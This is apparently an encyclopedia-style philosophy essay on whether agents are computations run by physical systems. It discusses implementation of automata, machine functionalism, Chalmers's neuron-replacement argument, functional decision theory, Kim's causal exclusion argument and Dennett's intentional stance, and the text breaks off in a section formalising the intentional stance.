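# Agents as Computations Run by Physical Systems

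## What it means to call an agent a computation

Computationalism about agency is the view in the philosophy of mind that an agent is a certain kind of computation carried out by a physical system. An agent here is a system that perceives, has goals and acts on its surroundings to further them. On this view, a person is an agent because of the program their brain runs, and anything else that ran the same program would also be an agent. The view combines physicalism, which holds that everything, including minds and agents, is physical or fixed by the physical facts, with the computational theory of cognition, which explains the behaviour of thinking creatures by the computations they perform. Its two main rivals are the view that agency depends on how an observer can best interpret a system and the view that only organisms that maintain themselves can be agents.

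### Agents

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* starts from the idea that an agent is a being with the capacity to act. Philosophers usually use "act" in a narrower sense than the one in which acid acts on metal. Their standard conception, which goes back to Elizabeth Anscombe (1957) and Donald Davidson (1963), explains action in terms of intentional action. For example, someone who turns on a light may unintentionally alert a burglar. Alerting the burglar is still something the person does, but only because the same event was intentional under the description "turning on the light".

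Davidson added a causal theory. An event is an intentional action when it is caused in the right way by mental states that make sense of it from the agent's point of view, such as a desire for light and a belief about the switch. The qualification "in the right way" is needed because an intention can cause the intended movement without the person acting. Davidson imagined a climber who intends to loosen his grip on a rope to get rid of the man hanging from it. The intention unnerves him so badly that his grip slips.

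On this theory, a being can act intentionally if and only if it has the right functional organisation, meaning inner states that would cause the right movements in the right way. This is close to functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by its causal role and not by its material. But most of the theory's defenders take beliefs and desires to be representations whose content could be put into a sentence, and Davidson thought that only creatures with language have them. A bacterium that swims towards food would then not be acting at all. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, argues that this problem arose because philosophers took human intentional action as their model case, and then found it hard to give a positive account of anything more elementary. One solution is to keep the standard theory as an account of intentional agency only, and to accept that there are simpler kinds of agency.

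Researchers in robotics, artificial intelligence and theoretical biology have proposed many broader definitions. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency* (2009), compared a number of them and found a common core. An agent is a system that is distinct from its environment and does something there by itself, in accordance with some goal or norm. A system can meet these conditions without language or a brain.

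Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook of artificial intelligence counts as an agent anything that can be viewed as sensing its environment and acting on it. Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, pointed out that this is too broad, because every program qualifies if its "environment" is whatever supplies the input and takes the output. They added that an autonomous agent must be part of the environment it senses, pursue its own agenda over time, and act in ways that affect what it senses later. A payroll program fails this test because the cheques it prints do not normally change its next input and because it runs once and stops. A bacterium passes, and so does a thermostat, which Franklin and Graesser accepted as an extreme case.

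Not everyone accepts that a thermostat is an agent. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that a thermostat only reacts and has no inner dynamics with which to weigh alternatives, and concludes that outward behaviour is not enough to define agency. Defining an agent as something that perceives, has goals and acts to further them does not settle whether a thermostat is one, because the definition does not specify what it means to have a goal. The thermostat is a useful borderline case because its program is small enough to write out in full.

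### Physicalism and supervenience

The philosopher David Lewis explained the idea behind physicalism with a dot-matrix picture. Such a picture can be symmetrical or cluttered, but it consists only of dots and gaps. Anyone who copied the dots exactly would also copy the symmetry. Philosophers say that the symmetry supervenes on the dots. In general, one set of properties supervenes on another when no two things can differ in the first without differing in the second. Davidson brought the term into the philosophy of mind in 1970 with the claim that there is no mental difference without a physical difference. The converse does not hold, because two things can differ physically without differing mentally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) gives the example of a washing machine and a paper bag, which are physically very different but both lack minds.

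The strength of the claim depends on what "can" means. Even a dualist, who thinks of minds as something beyond matter, may accept that two people can't differ only in their minds under the laws of nature. Physicalists go further and hold that no possible world could match ours in every physical respect and differ from it in any other. Applied to agents, this means that a complete physical description of the world determines which agents it contains, though they may be hard to identify from that description.

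Many philosophers doubt that supervenience is enough for physicalism. The set whose only member is Socrates exists wherever Socrates does, so the facts about the set supervene on the facts about the man, yet a set is a very different thing from a man. A stronger physicalism claims identity, either between tokens or between types. A type is a kind or pattern, and a token is a particular instance of it. The word "noon" contains four letter tokens but only two letter types. Token physicalism identifies each particular thing or event with a physical one, so one person's headache this morning is some event in that person's brain. Type physicalism identifies each property with a physical property, so pain is a certain kind of neural activity wherever it occurs.

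*Physicalism* (2001), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes drawbacks of both token and type physicalism. Token physicalism is too weak by itself, because someone can accept it and still believe that brain events have additional, non-physical properties. Type physicalism conflicts with multiple realisability, the thesis that creatures of physically different kinds can share a mental state. Computationalists expect one program to run on more than one kind of hardware, so they need a form of physicalism that allows multiple realisability, as supervenience does.

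### Computations and the systems that run them

In mathematics, a computation is an abstract object. Theorems about Turing machines, the idealised symbol-manipulating devices that Alan Turing described in the 1930s, are true whether or not anybody builds one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* contrasts abstract computation with concrete computation, which laptops do and brains may do. Concrete computation also differs from simulation. A program can model the flow of a river, but that does not mean the river computes.

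One of the simplest abstract computations is a finite-state automaton. It has a finite set of internal states, a finite set of inputs, usually a set of outputs, and a table that gives the next state and the output for every pair of state and input. A controller for a heater needs only two states, IDLE and HEAT, and two inputs, COLD and WARM:

| State | Input | Next state | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
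| IDLE | COLD | HEAT | ON |
| IDLE | WARM | IDLE | OFF |
| HEAT | COLD | HEAT | ON |
| HEAT | WARM | IDLE | OFF |

The table's four rows define the whole automaton. The words in capitals are arbitrary labels. In this table the next state depends only on the input, so the state only records the last reading. A controller that waited for two warm readings in a row before switching off would need a third state. Given a starting state and a series of inputs, the table determines everything that follows. For example, starting from IDLE, the inputs COLD, COLD, WARM lead to HEAT, HEAT, and then IDLE. This sequence of states is called a run of the automaton.

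Implementation is the relation between an abstract computation and a physical system that carries it out. Suppose a wall thermostat contains a metal strip that bends as the air cools, until it closes an electrical contact. The strip has a continuous range of positions, but the automaton has only two states, so we group the positions. Those in which the contact is closed count as HEAT, and all others count as IDLE. Air below 19 °C counts as COLD and warmer air as WARM, while current in the heater's wire counts as ON and no current as OFF. The thermostat implements the controller if its behavior matches all four rows of the controller's table. For example, when the strip is in an IDLE position and the air is COLD, the strip must move to a HEAT position and current must flow.

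The philosopher Hilary Putnam proposed the general form of this test, now called the simple mapping account, in the 1960s. It requires a mapping f from the physical states of the system, or from groups of them, to the states of the computation, and it requires the physical transitions to mirror the computational ones. For an automaton with inputs and outputs, suppose the table contains the row (S, I) → (S′, O′). Then whenever the system is in a physical state s with f(s) = S and receives a physical input i with f(i) = I, it must go into some state s′ and produce some output o′ with f(s′) = S′ and f(o′) = O′. The definition doesn't require any particular material, such as metal strips or neurons, so a microchip that holds its state as a voltage can also satisfy it, under a different f.

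The word "whenever" is ambiguous, because the second clause could cover only what actually happens or also what would happen under other conditions. Imagine a second thermostat whose contact has welded shut. On a night that stays cold throughout, both thermostats stay in HEAT and warm the room equally. If the clause covers only what happens that night, the broken thermostat implements the controller as well as the working one does. The philosopher David Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, therefore requires every row to hold reliably, including rows that never come up. The thermostat's contact must be able to open if the air warms, so the welded device does not implement the automaton, even though it matches one run of it. Chalmers applies the same standard to people, arguing that a videotape of someone's life could pass through the same sequence of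 states as the person without being a cognitive system. According to the triviality arguments, almost every object runs almost every program if the simple mapping account is left unrestricted, but philosophers disagree about how much to add to it.

### Three readings of the thesis

The sentence "an agent is a computation" is ambiguous. "Computation" can mean a program or a run of it, and "is" can mean that the agent is identical to a computation or that it has a certain property.

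Taken most literally, calling an agent a computation identifies it with an abstract program, which is a type. Two houses with thermostats running the same program would then contain the same agent, much as two copies of a novel contain the same novel. Smashing both thermostats would not destroy the agent, because a program has no location in space or time. The obvious difficulty is that agents act, and the thermostat's program, a table of four rows, does not heat a room. This reading is also in some tension with physicalism. The physical facts may well determine which programs are running, but the program itself seems to be an abstract object, related to the machine roughly as the set containing only Socrates is related to Socrates.

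Someone who wants agents to have effects can instead identify the agent with a token, one physical run of the program, such as the operation of this thermostat in this hallway from installation to disposal. A run has a location and causes things, and two houses running the same program contain two agents. But the view needs a rule for when one run ends and another begins. It is unclear whether a power cut interrupts a run or ends it, and whether a run continues if an engineer moves the program to new hardware halfway through. The view also makes a person a kind of long event, which is not how people normally think of whoever makes their decisions.

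On the remaining reading, the agent is the physical system itself, such as the thermostat or the animal, rather than the program or the run, and it is an agent because it runs a program of the right kind. This reading best fits the account of minds that Chalmers (2012) gives in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*. He writes that a system is cognitive "in virtue of implementing some computation", and he contrasts this with digestion. A stomach implements some computation, as every physical system does, but a computer could run the same computation without digesting anything, so the computation is not what makes the stomach's activity digestion. Cognition is different, on his account, because anything that ran the right computation would be cognitive. Someone who accepts this reading has to assume the least, since they need not hold that an abstract object acts or that an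 event has goals. But the reading also explains less, because it gives a condition for being an agent and none for being the same agent as yesterday.

Chalmers was writing about minds, and applying his account to agents means also considering their surroundings. The heater controller's table also describes a valve that refills a water tank, if COLD stands for a low water level and ON for an open valve. The two devices run the same computation, although one keeps a room warm and the other keeps a tank full. Franklin and Graesser also require that an agent's actions affect what it senses later. For the heater, this happens through the air in the room, and none of the table's four rows describes it. A computationalist can accept that the heater and the valve are exactly the same kind of agent, or restrict the mapping so that only a temperature can count as COLD. Chalmers allows restrictions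 on how physical inputs and outputs map to formal ones, but this one makes agency depend on more than the program.

On any of the three readings, a defender of the thesis has to answer three questions. The first is which computations are running. Chalmers grants that there is no canonical mapping from an object to "the" computation it performs, since the machine on his desk was running a text editor, a clock program and various parts of each, all at once. But he holds that whether an object runs any given computation is an objective matter. The second question is which of the running computations are agents, and reasonable answers can differ widely, as the thermostat shows. The third is how many agents there are. Franklin and Graesser describe Sumpy, a program that maintains a computer's file system. Its four parts move through the directories, compress files, make backups and put Sumpy to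 sleep when the system is busy. Each part meets their definition of an agent and so does the whole, so it is not obvious whether there is one agent, four or five, or what happens to the number when someone copies Sumpy to a second machine.

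## The case for identifying agents with computations that physical systems run

In the early 1960s the leading physicalist theory of mind identified each kind of mental state with a kind of brain state. In a series of papers that decade, Hilary Putnam proposed instead that mental states are like the states in a machine's table. Philosophers now call this machine functionalism.

### Machine functionalism

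In *The nature of mental states* (1975, first published in 1967), Putnam offered an empirical hypothesis about what pain is, rather than about what the word "pain" means. He compared it to the discovery that temperature is mean molecular kinetic energy. People can know that a stove is hot without having heard of molecules, so the two concepts differ, but they refer to the same property.

Putnam models an organism as a probabilistic automaton, which is like the finite-state automaton that controls a heater except that its table contains probabilities. For every state S and every complete set of sensory inputs I, the table gives the probability of each next state, Pr(S′ | S, I), and of each motor output, Pr(O′ | S, I). A deterministic machine is the special case in which all these probabilities are 0 or 1.

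The table doesn't describe the states themselves, only how they lead to one another and to outputs. Block, in *What is functionalism*, illustrates this with a machine that reports whether it has received an odd or an even number of 1s. It has two states, S1 and S2, and his definition of S1 mentions neither of them. Something is in S1 if and only if there are two properties P and Q such that:

- if it has P and receives a 1, it comes to have Q and emits "Odd";
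- if it has Q and receives a 1, it comes to have P and emits "Even"; and
- it has P.

P could be a voltage or the position of a lever. Functionalists define pain in the same way, by its causes and effects. Block's examples of the effects include saying "ouch", being distracted and wondering whether one is ill.

Putnam's hypothesis about pain has four clauses. The first is that every organism capable of pain is a probabilistic automaton, which is empty by his own account because everything is a probabilistic automaton under some description. The second is that every such organism has an appropriate kind of functional organisation. The third is that no such organism divides into parts that each have that kind of organisation, which stops a swarm of bees from counting as a single subject of pain. The fourth is that the organism is in pain when and only when it receives some inputs from a particular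 set.

Putnam said little about what the appropriate organisation is, but he thought it must include something like a preference function, which ranks outcomes, and something like an inductive logic, which lets the organism learn from experience. The pain inputs must rank very low on the preference function. These two components, together with sensory inputs and motor outputs, roughly specify an agent, so Putnam's theory of pain already contains a theory of agency. The third clause would be a substantial restriction if it applied to agents in general, because it would disqualify Sumpy, the file-managing program whose four parts each meet the same definition of an agent as the whole.

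Machine functionalism combines functionalism with computationalism, the view that the brain's functional organisation is computational. Williams (2023) distinguishes the two in *Implementation and Interpretation*. Someone could accept functionalism, holding that a belief is whatever plays a certain causal role, but reject computationalism by denying that the role is computational. Anyone who calls an agent a computation accepts both views.

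### Putnam's argument against brain states

If pain is a brain state, there must be some physical-chemical state that an organism's brain is in whenever the organism is in pain, and only then. Putnam pointed out that this state must be possible for the brains of mammals, reptiles and octopuses, and for the brain of any extraterrestrial that could feel pain. It must also be physically impossible in any creature that can't feel pain.

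Putnam granted that such a state might exist. The eyes of octopuses and mammals have almost the same structure, although they evolved separately and from different kinds of cells, and perhaps evolution always produces the same chemistry of pain too. But the brain-state theory covers every psychological state, so a single counterexample would refute it. Putnam suggested hunger as a candidate. If octopuses and mammals both get hungry, but the physical-chemical state underlying hunger differs between them, then hunger is not a brain state. He thought it "overwhelmingly probable" that there is such an example. A defender of the theory could define "octopus state or mammal state" as one physical state, but Putnam dismissed this as ad hoc.

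The other half of his argument is about how people recognise these states. Nobody would call an animal thirsty if it did not try to drink and did not change its behaviour once it had drunk enough. Similar behaviour is some reason to expect similar functional organisation, but a much weaker reason to expect similar chemistry. So any animal that counts as thirsty will seem to have roughly the same functional organisation as other thirsty animals.

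This is an argument from plausibility. Putnam had no measurements of hunger in octopuses, and he called the detailed verification of either hypothesis a "Utopian" task. Critics have since disputed whether an octopus and a mammal share one state or have two similar ones. Part of the functional theory's advantage also comes from the choice of examples. As Putnam acknowledged, people identify hunger and thirst by their connections with behaviour. That makes the argument more convincing for an agent's goals than for pain, which most people identify by how it feels.

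The argument also does not settle whether physicalism is true. Putnam noted that a body together with an immaterial soul could be a probabilistic automaton, so a machine functionalist can be a dualist. A machine functionalist who says that physical systems run the computations is making an additional claim.

### Replacing a brain neuron by neuron

Chalmers defends computational sufficiency, the claim that everything with the right organisation has a mind. This is a stronger claim than that an octopus and a person can share hunger, and it doesn't follow from it. His argument starts from a system's causal topology, which is the pattern of interaction among its parts, whatever they are made of. A property is an organisational invariant if it survives every change that preserves this pattern, such as stretching the system or swapping a small part for another that does the same job. Flying and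 digestion are not organisational invariants. An aeroplane, for example, can keep its causal topology while it is on the ground.

Chalmers argues that mental properties are different, and he gives separate arguments for two kinds. Psychological properties, such as learning, perception and belief, are defined by their causal roles. If two systems have the same causal topology, their states play the same roles, so the systems share these properties as long as their relations to the environment are also suitable. Phenomenal properties are the ways experiences feel, and it is much less obvious that a causal role could define the look of red. For these, Chalmers relies on a thought experiment about gradual replacement.

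Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, supposes for the sake of argument that Robot, a silicon copy of him with exactly his functional organisation, has no experiences. Surgeons could turn him into a copy of Robot in small steps. They first replace one neuron with a chip that responds to the same electrical and chemical signals with the same outputs. They then replace a neighbouring neuron, connect the two chips directly, and continue until only chips remain. The functional organisation stays the same throughout, so every system in the series behaves as Chalmers would.

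The first system is conscious and the last is assumed not to be, so experience must disappear along the way, either suddenly or gradually. If it disappears suddenly, swapping one neuron, or even a few molecules within one, eliminates a whole field of experience. Chalmers finds this hard to believe because no known fundamental law contains such a jump.

If experience fades gradually, a system about halfway along, whom Chalmers calls Joe, has only faint experiences. At a basketball game, Joe exclaims over the bright red and yellow uniforms but experiences a tepid pink. He complains about the noise but hears a distant rumble. Joe is conscious and reasons as well as Chalmers does, yet he is mistaken about nearly everything he experiences. People who deny that they are blind make similar mistakes, but Chalmers attributes these to impaired reasoning. He concludes that experience probably doesn't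 fade and that Robot is conscious.

The philosopher John Searle gave a different account of what might happen to a patient in this situation. The patient notices that he is going blind and wants to cry out, but hears his own voice calmly reporting a red object. His beliefs about his experience are true but have no effect on his behaviour. Chalmers replies that nothing in the patient's head could be the new belief that he is going blind. The remaining neurons are doing exactly what they did when they supported his ordinary beliefs, and Searle would not want to say that the chips have beliefs of their own.

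A second version of the experiment is meant to show that the copy's experiences are also of the same kind. Suppose Chalmers sees red where his silicon copy sees blue. Somewhere in the series there must be two systems that differ in no more than a tenth of their parts but have noticeably different experiences. Surgeons could install the silicon version of the differing part in the first system's head as a backup, with a switch between it and the neural version. Each flip of the switch would change red to blue or back, but the person would never notice, because the functional organisation would stay the same. Chalmers considers this even less credible than the case of Joe.

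He concludes only that, under the actual laws of nature, the same fine-grained organisation always brings the same experience. He doesn't claim that experience is nothing more than organisation, and he accepts that a property dualist could agree with him. Mogensen points out in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that the principle could hold even if the laws of nature allowed only neurons and similar materials to have the required organisation. In that case, the argument would be sound, but no silicon mind could exist.

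The case for agency depends much less on the thought experiment. Having a goal and acting on it are psychological properties in Chalmers's sense, so on his account they carry over to Robot by definition, whether or not Robot feels anything. Someone who rejects the claim about experience can still accept that Robot perceives the game and wants to see the players. Philosophers who think that nothing can really want something without being conscious can't give this reply, so for them the case for silicon agents does depend on the thought experiment about Joe.

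The argument is also limited to systems that match a brain part by part, probably at the level of neurons. It doesn't cover a system that merely behaves in the same way, such as a giant table that lists a response to every possible input, and Chalmers doubts that behaviour alone is enough for a mind. He links organisation to computation using what he calls a combinatorial-state automaton. Its state is a list of values [S¹, S², S³, …], one for each part of the system, and its rules give each part's next value from all the current values and the inputs. As long as each part has finitely many states that matter, such an automaton can capture any causal topology, and any system that implements it shares that topology. If being an agent is an organisational invariant, then for every agent there is a computation that would make anything running it an agent too, given suitable surroundings.

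### Choosing the output of an algorithm

A computation can run in several places at once, and some decision theorists think this should change how agents choose. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) developed a theory in which an agent treats her decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output would be best. Another paper on functional decision theory, *Cheating Death in Damascus*, describes agents as "instantiations of a particular decision algorithm", combined with their degrees of belief and preferences.

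The standard illustration is a prisoner's dilemma against an exact psychological twin. The agent and her twin sit in separate rooms and can't communicate. Each must cooperate or defect, and both know that they reason in the same way. Yudkowsky and Soares give these payoffs to the agent, in dollars that stand for how much she values each outcome:

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
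| Agent cooperates | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent defects | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

According to causal decision theory, one of the two standard theories of rational choice, she should compare her options only by what each would cause. Let p be her probability that her twin cooperates. Cooperating is worth 1,000,000p to her. Defecting is worth 1,001,000p + 1,000(1 − p), which equals 1,000,000p + 1,000. Defecting is better by $1,000 whatever p is, so she defects. Her twin does the same, and they get $1,000 each.

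A functional decision theorist objects that two of the four outcomes can't happen. The twins run the same function on the same input, so they can't give different answers, just as two working calculators can't for 6,288 + 1,048. If the function outputs "cooperate", both cooperate and the agent gets $1,000,000. If it outputs "defect", both defect and she gets $1,000. She therefore cooperates.

The two theories have almost the same formula. A causal decision theorist chooses the act a that maximises

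E(V | do(Act = a), Obs = x),

and a functional decision theorist chooses the a that maximises

E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)).

E(V | …) is the expected value of the outcome, x is what the agent has observed, P is the agent's probabilities, and G is a graph of what depends on what. The operator "do" sets a variable to a chosen value and recalculates whatever depends on it, leaving everything else unchanged. In the first formula she imagines changing her bodily act, and in the second she imagines changing the output of her decision procedure, which also determines her twin's act. Yudkowsky and Soares say that causal decision theorists intervene on the token and functional decision theorists on the type.

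Evidential decision theory, the other standard theory, also recommends cooperating, because cooperating is evidence that one's twin will cooperate too. It disagrees with functional decision theory when a correlation has nothing to do with the agent's reasoning. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a world in which smoking is harmless, but an arterial lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer. An evidential decision theorist avoids smoking because it would be evidence that she has the lesion. A functional decision theorist smokes if she enjoys it, because the lesion doesn't compute her decision function and won't change with its output.

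The other system doesn't need to be an exact copy. In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take only a closed box, or take both it and an open box containing $1,000. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has put $1,000,000 in the closed box if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing if she predicted that the agent would take both. To be this accurate, the predictor must have some representation of the agent's decision function. Taking only the closed box therefore has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, while taking both has an expected value of 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

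The theory lacks a satisfactory account of how to reason about logically impossible worlds, which Yudkowsky and Soares call its main drawback. If the agent's function in fact outputs "cooperate", it does so by logical necessity, and a world in which it outputs "defect" is as impossible as one in which 6,288 + 1,048 is not 7,336. The agent still has to work out what would happen in that world, and Yudkowsky and Soares's formula works only if someone supplies the graph G. The theory also needs a way to tell when two algorithms are similar enough for it to treat their outputs as linked, and the philosopher William MacAskill has questioned whether there is always a fact about which function a physical system computes.

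Yudkowsky and Soares argue for functional decision theory mainly on the grounds that its followers end up richer in these dilemmas. Causal decision theorists reply that the dilemmas reward irrational people, so getting richer is little evidence for the theory. Even if the theory is correct, it doesn't settle whether agents are computations. Yudkowsky and Soares say they are agnostic about the metaphysical status of computations, and their advice would make equal sense to a human who knew that someone else's brain was computing the same function as her own, whether the two of them were one agent or two. But the theory does make computations matter in practice, because a choice between cooperating and defecting can depend on whether two systems run the same one.

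### Whether the computation causes anything

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* gives the example of Jennie, who eats a peach, presumably because she wants one. Davidson's theory of action requires her desire to cause the movement. The encyclopedia's *Mental Causation* explains that such causation also matters for responsibility, because people hold others responsible according to whether they acted intentionally. But Jennie's movement also has a complete physical explanation in terms of her neurons and muscles, so it is unclear what remains for the desire to cause.

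The philosopher Jaegwon Kim turned this worry into an argument, which he refined in several works up to *Physicalism, or Something Near Enough* (2005). It has the form of a reductio, according to the review of that book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Kim assumes that mental states have effects and derives a contradiction from four further premises:

1. Supervenience: mental properties supervene on physical ones, so Jennie's desire has some physical basis N in her brain.
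2. Irreducibility: the mental property is not identical to any physical property.
3. Closure: every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause.
4. Exclusion: no event has more than one sufficient cause, unless it is overdetermined, as when two bullets reach a victim's heart together.

Suppose that Jennie's desire causes her hand to move. By closure, the movement also has a sufficient physical cause, and N is the natural candidate. By irreducibility, the desire is not N. By exclusion, only one of the two can cause the movement, since this isn't a case like the death of someone shot twice, where each shot was enough to kill. Closure requires the physical cause, so the desire doesn't cause the movement, which contradicts the assumption.

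The argument applies to any computation that many materials can run. A thermostat switches a heater on because its strip has bent far enough to close a contact. If the strip's exact position is sufficient for the current to flow, the thermostat's being in the state HEAT seems to contribute nothing further. This is awkward for computationalists because the irreducibility premise comes from their own best argument. HEAT can't be identical to a position of a metal strip if a microchip can also be in HEAT.

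Kim's solution is to give up irreducibility wherever he can. If a causal role defines a state, he identifies each instance of that state with the physical state that fills the role in that creature, so the instance has all of the physical state's effects. He thinks this works for beliefs and desires but not for the felt qualities of experience, partly because one can conceive of an itch playing the causal role of pain. Agents, in the sense of systems with goals, would therefore still affect the world. But Putnam had wanted hunger in an octopus and hunger in a mammal to be one property with one set of causal powers, and under Kim's solution they would not be.

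Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit proposed a different solution around 1990. They distinguished properties that cause an effect from properties that "program for" it by ensuring that something is present to cause it. In one of their examples, a sealed flask cracks when the water in it boils. Particular molecules break the glass, but the temperature of the water makes it nearly certain that some molecules will strike hard enough. Someone who knows about the temperature learns that the flask would have cracked even if those molecules had missed, which a list of molecular collisions would leave out. In the same way, HEAT ensures that the strip is in one of the positions that close the contact.

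Program explanation shows why it is useful to describe a thermostat or a person as running a program. But Jackson and Pettit concede Kim's main point, because they accept that the programming property does not itself produce the effect. On Davidson's theory, Jennie's desire has to cause her movement, not just guarantee that something else will. An objection that Ned Block raised to Kim gives the computationalist some support. If higher-level properties never cause anything, then neurons may lose their causal powers to molecules, and molecules to particles, and there may be no lowest level where this stops. Kim answered that a neural property can be identical to a complex property of a neuron's parts, so it keeps its causal powers. That answer is harder to give for a property that both strips and microchips can have.

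Other philosophers reject Kim's picture of causation. On James Woodward's interventionist account, X is a cause of Y if an outside intervention that changes X would change Y in at least some circumstances. Suppose the thermostat's contact closes when the strip bends by 2 mm or more, and the strip is now bent by 2.6 mm. Pushing it to 2.5 or 2.9 mm doesn't affect the current, but pushing it below 2 mm, which is the change from HEAT to IDLE, stops the current. On this account, HEAT is a cause. The strip's position is also a cause, since some changes to it affect the current, but the two don't compete in the way Kim's exclusion principle requires.

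In 2009, Christian List and Peter Menzies went further with a stricter definition, which requires the effect to be present when the cause is present and absent when the cause is absent. If the strip had not been bent by exactly 2.6 mm, it would probably have been in a nearby position that also closes the contact, and the heater would still have been on. The exact position therefore fails the test while HEAT passes it, so the higher-level cause excludes the lower-level one.

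The interventionist reply faces a technical objection. Testing one cause usually means holding the others fixed, but nobody can change HEAT while holding the strip's position fixed. Woodward responded that a property's own physical basis doesn't have to be held fixed. This is reasonable, since supervenience makes it impossible to change the property while holding that basis fixed, but it means that the account partly assumes that higher-level causes are legitimate. Kim also thought that agency needs causes that actually produce their effects, and that counterfactual dependence was too weak. If he is right, the interventionist reply describes a different relation from the one agency needs. But fundamental physics doesn't obviously contain production in his sense, and scientists who test drugs or circuits look for the kind of dependence that Woodward describes.

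Computationalists have a particular reason to prefer Woodward's account. Chalmers requires an implementation to follow every row of its table reliably, including rows that never come up, so a system that runs a program already has states that make a difference to what it does next. But this supports causal claims only about computations that a physical system is running. An engineer can intervene on such a system by bending a strip or rewriting a chip's memory, but no experiment could change what a mathematical function outputs for a given input. When the agent in the twin dilemma imagines a different output for her decision function, she isn't imagining an intervention in Woodward's sense, and his account gives no reason to think that the abstract function causes either twin to cooperate.

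## The view that agency depends on how a system is best interpreted

The philosopher Daniel Dennett started from how people predict a system's behaviour, whereas computationalists look for agents among the programs that physical systems run. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), he examined systems whose behaviour people can at least sometimes explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to them. He later argued that having beliefs and desires just means being reliably predictable in this way. On this view, an agent is a system that observers can predict well by treating it as an agent, whatever goes on inside it.

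### Three stances

Dennett's essay *True Believers*, which *Grokking the Intentional Stance* summarises, describes three ways of predicting what a system will do. From the physical stance, an observer applies the laws of physics to the system's material, for example to predict how a rock will slide down a slope. From the design stance, the observer ignores the material and assumes that the system will do what its designers intended. Most people predict what their computers will do this way, but the predictions fail if physical conditions stop the computer from working as designed, for example if it is dropped into liquid helium.

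An observer who takes the intentional stance treats the system as a rational agent. They work out what it ought to believe and want, then predict that it will act on its beliefs to further its goals. As a rule of thumb, it ought to believe the truths that matter to its interests and that its experience has made available. A person ought to want things like food, comfort and the absence of pain. The observer starts by assuming that the system is perfectly rational and revises this assumption when the system falls short.

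The thermostat is the limiting case of a system whose behaviour an observer can predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. It needs only a handful, such as the belief that the room is too cold. Dennett accepts these as minimal beliefs, and he sees no "magic moment" between the thermostat and a human being at which real beliefs begin. But the thermostat's beliefs are hardly about temperature, because the same mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. If the thermostat could also see the room and act on it in several ways, it would be much harder to connect to a tank without reorganising its insides. So for Dennett, whether a system's beliefs are about one thing rather than another is a matter of degree.

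Dennett argues that the intentional stance captures a real pattern and is more than a convenience for observers who can't do the physics. He imagines Martians so intelligent that they can predict every human movement from the microphysics, and to whom people are as simple as thermostats are to us. They would have no need to ascribe beliefs to anyone, but Dennett thinks they would miss the pattern if they didn't.

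### Real patterns

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) defined data as containing a real pattern if some description of them, "whether or not anyone can concoct it", is more efficient than a bit map, which lists the data piece by piece. For a picture made of ten rows of ninety dots, each black or white, the bit map takes 900 bits. If every row has ten black dots, then ten white ones, and so on, a much shorter description reproduces the whole picture. Ten bits are enough to pick out any of the 900 dots, so if nine dots are misplaced, listing them adds only about 90 bits. But if noise has flipped half the dots at random, listing the exceptions takes more space than the pattern saves.

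He applies this to the Game of Life, a grid of cells that the mathematician John Conway devised. Each cell is on or off and has eight neighbours. If exactly two neighbours are on, the cell stays as it is. If exactly three are on, the cell is on at the next step. With any other number, it is off. Anyone who applies this rule to every cell can predict the grid perfectly from the physical stance. But small patterns of on cells, called gliders, travel across the grid, and someone who knows about them can make rough predictions with far less work.

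In principle, gliders and similar parts can form a universal Turing machine, which can play chess. One estimate puts a self-reproducing version at about 10¹³ cells. An observer who knew which groups of cells stood for which moves could predict what would appear on the grid by working out White's best move, instead of updating trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps. The prediction might fail, because the program might play badly or stray cells might damage the machine. Dennett thinks this kind of prediction saves just as much work when someone predicts that a person will duck to avoid a brick.

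He also thinks that finding such a pattern means finding a causal power, in a sense close to James Woodward's. For example, the effect of a restaurant sign reading "Free Lunch" depends on what passers-by take it to mean. Changing the sign's meaning affects the size of the crowd more than changing its typeface, and an experimenter could test this.

The definition allows several real patterns in the same data. Dennett imagines two people, Brown and Jones, who interpret the behaviour of an acquaintance, Ella. Their accounts of her beliefs and desires agree in outline but differ in detail, so their predictions sometimes differ, such as whether she will order steak or lobster. Each is right often enough to profit from betting on her behaviour, and each dismisses his failed predictions as noise. Dennett holds that if neither can improve his account by studying these failures, no deeper fact makes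 one of them right about what Ella believes.

This is a weaker realism than many philosophers want. *Really Real Patterns* (2022) proposes a stricter test based on how hard it is to interpret a physical system as having the pattern. It argues that a short program can compute the interpretation when the pattern is well instantiated. But Dennett's view is also far from the idea that agency is whatever people agree to call agency. Timaite and Castelle come closer to that idea in *Agents without Agency* (2025). They argue from sociology and anthropology that agency is a status people attribute to one another, and that it can vary with the observer and the legal setting. Dennett would object that astrologers also agree on how to interpret people, but people don't get rich by betting on astrologers' predictions.

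### A mathematical version

In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) turned part of Dennett's idea into mathematics. They consider a system with finite sets of sensor values and actions, which acts and receives a sensor value at each step. Its policy gives the probability of each action after every possible history of sensor values and past actions. They call this a transducer. It describes how the system would act under any inputs, but leaves out its internal states.

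To interpret the system, a theorist describes an imaginary environment ε. This environment takes in the system's actions and returns a sensor value together with a signal, either ⊤ for success or ⊥ for no success. The system never observes the signal. Let V(π, ε) be the probability that a system with policy π achieves success at least once in ε. The policy is optimal for ε when

V(π′, ε) ≤ V(π, ε) for every policy π′.

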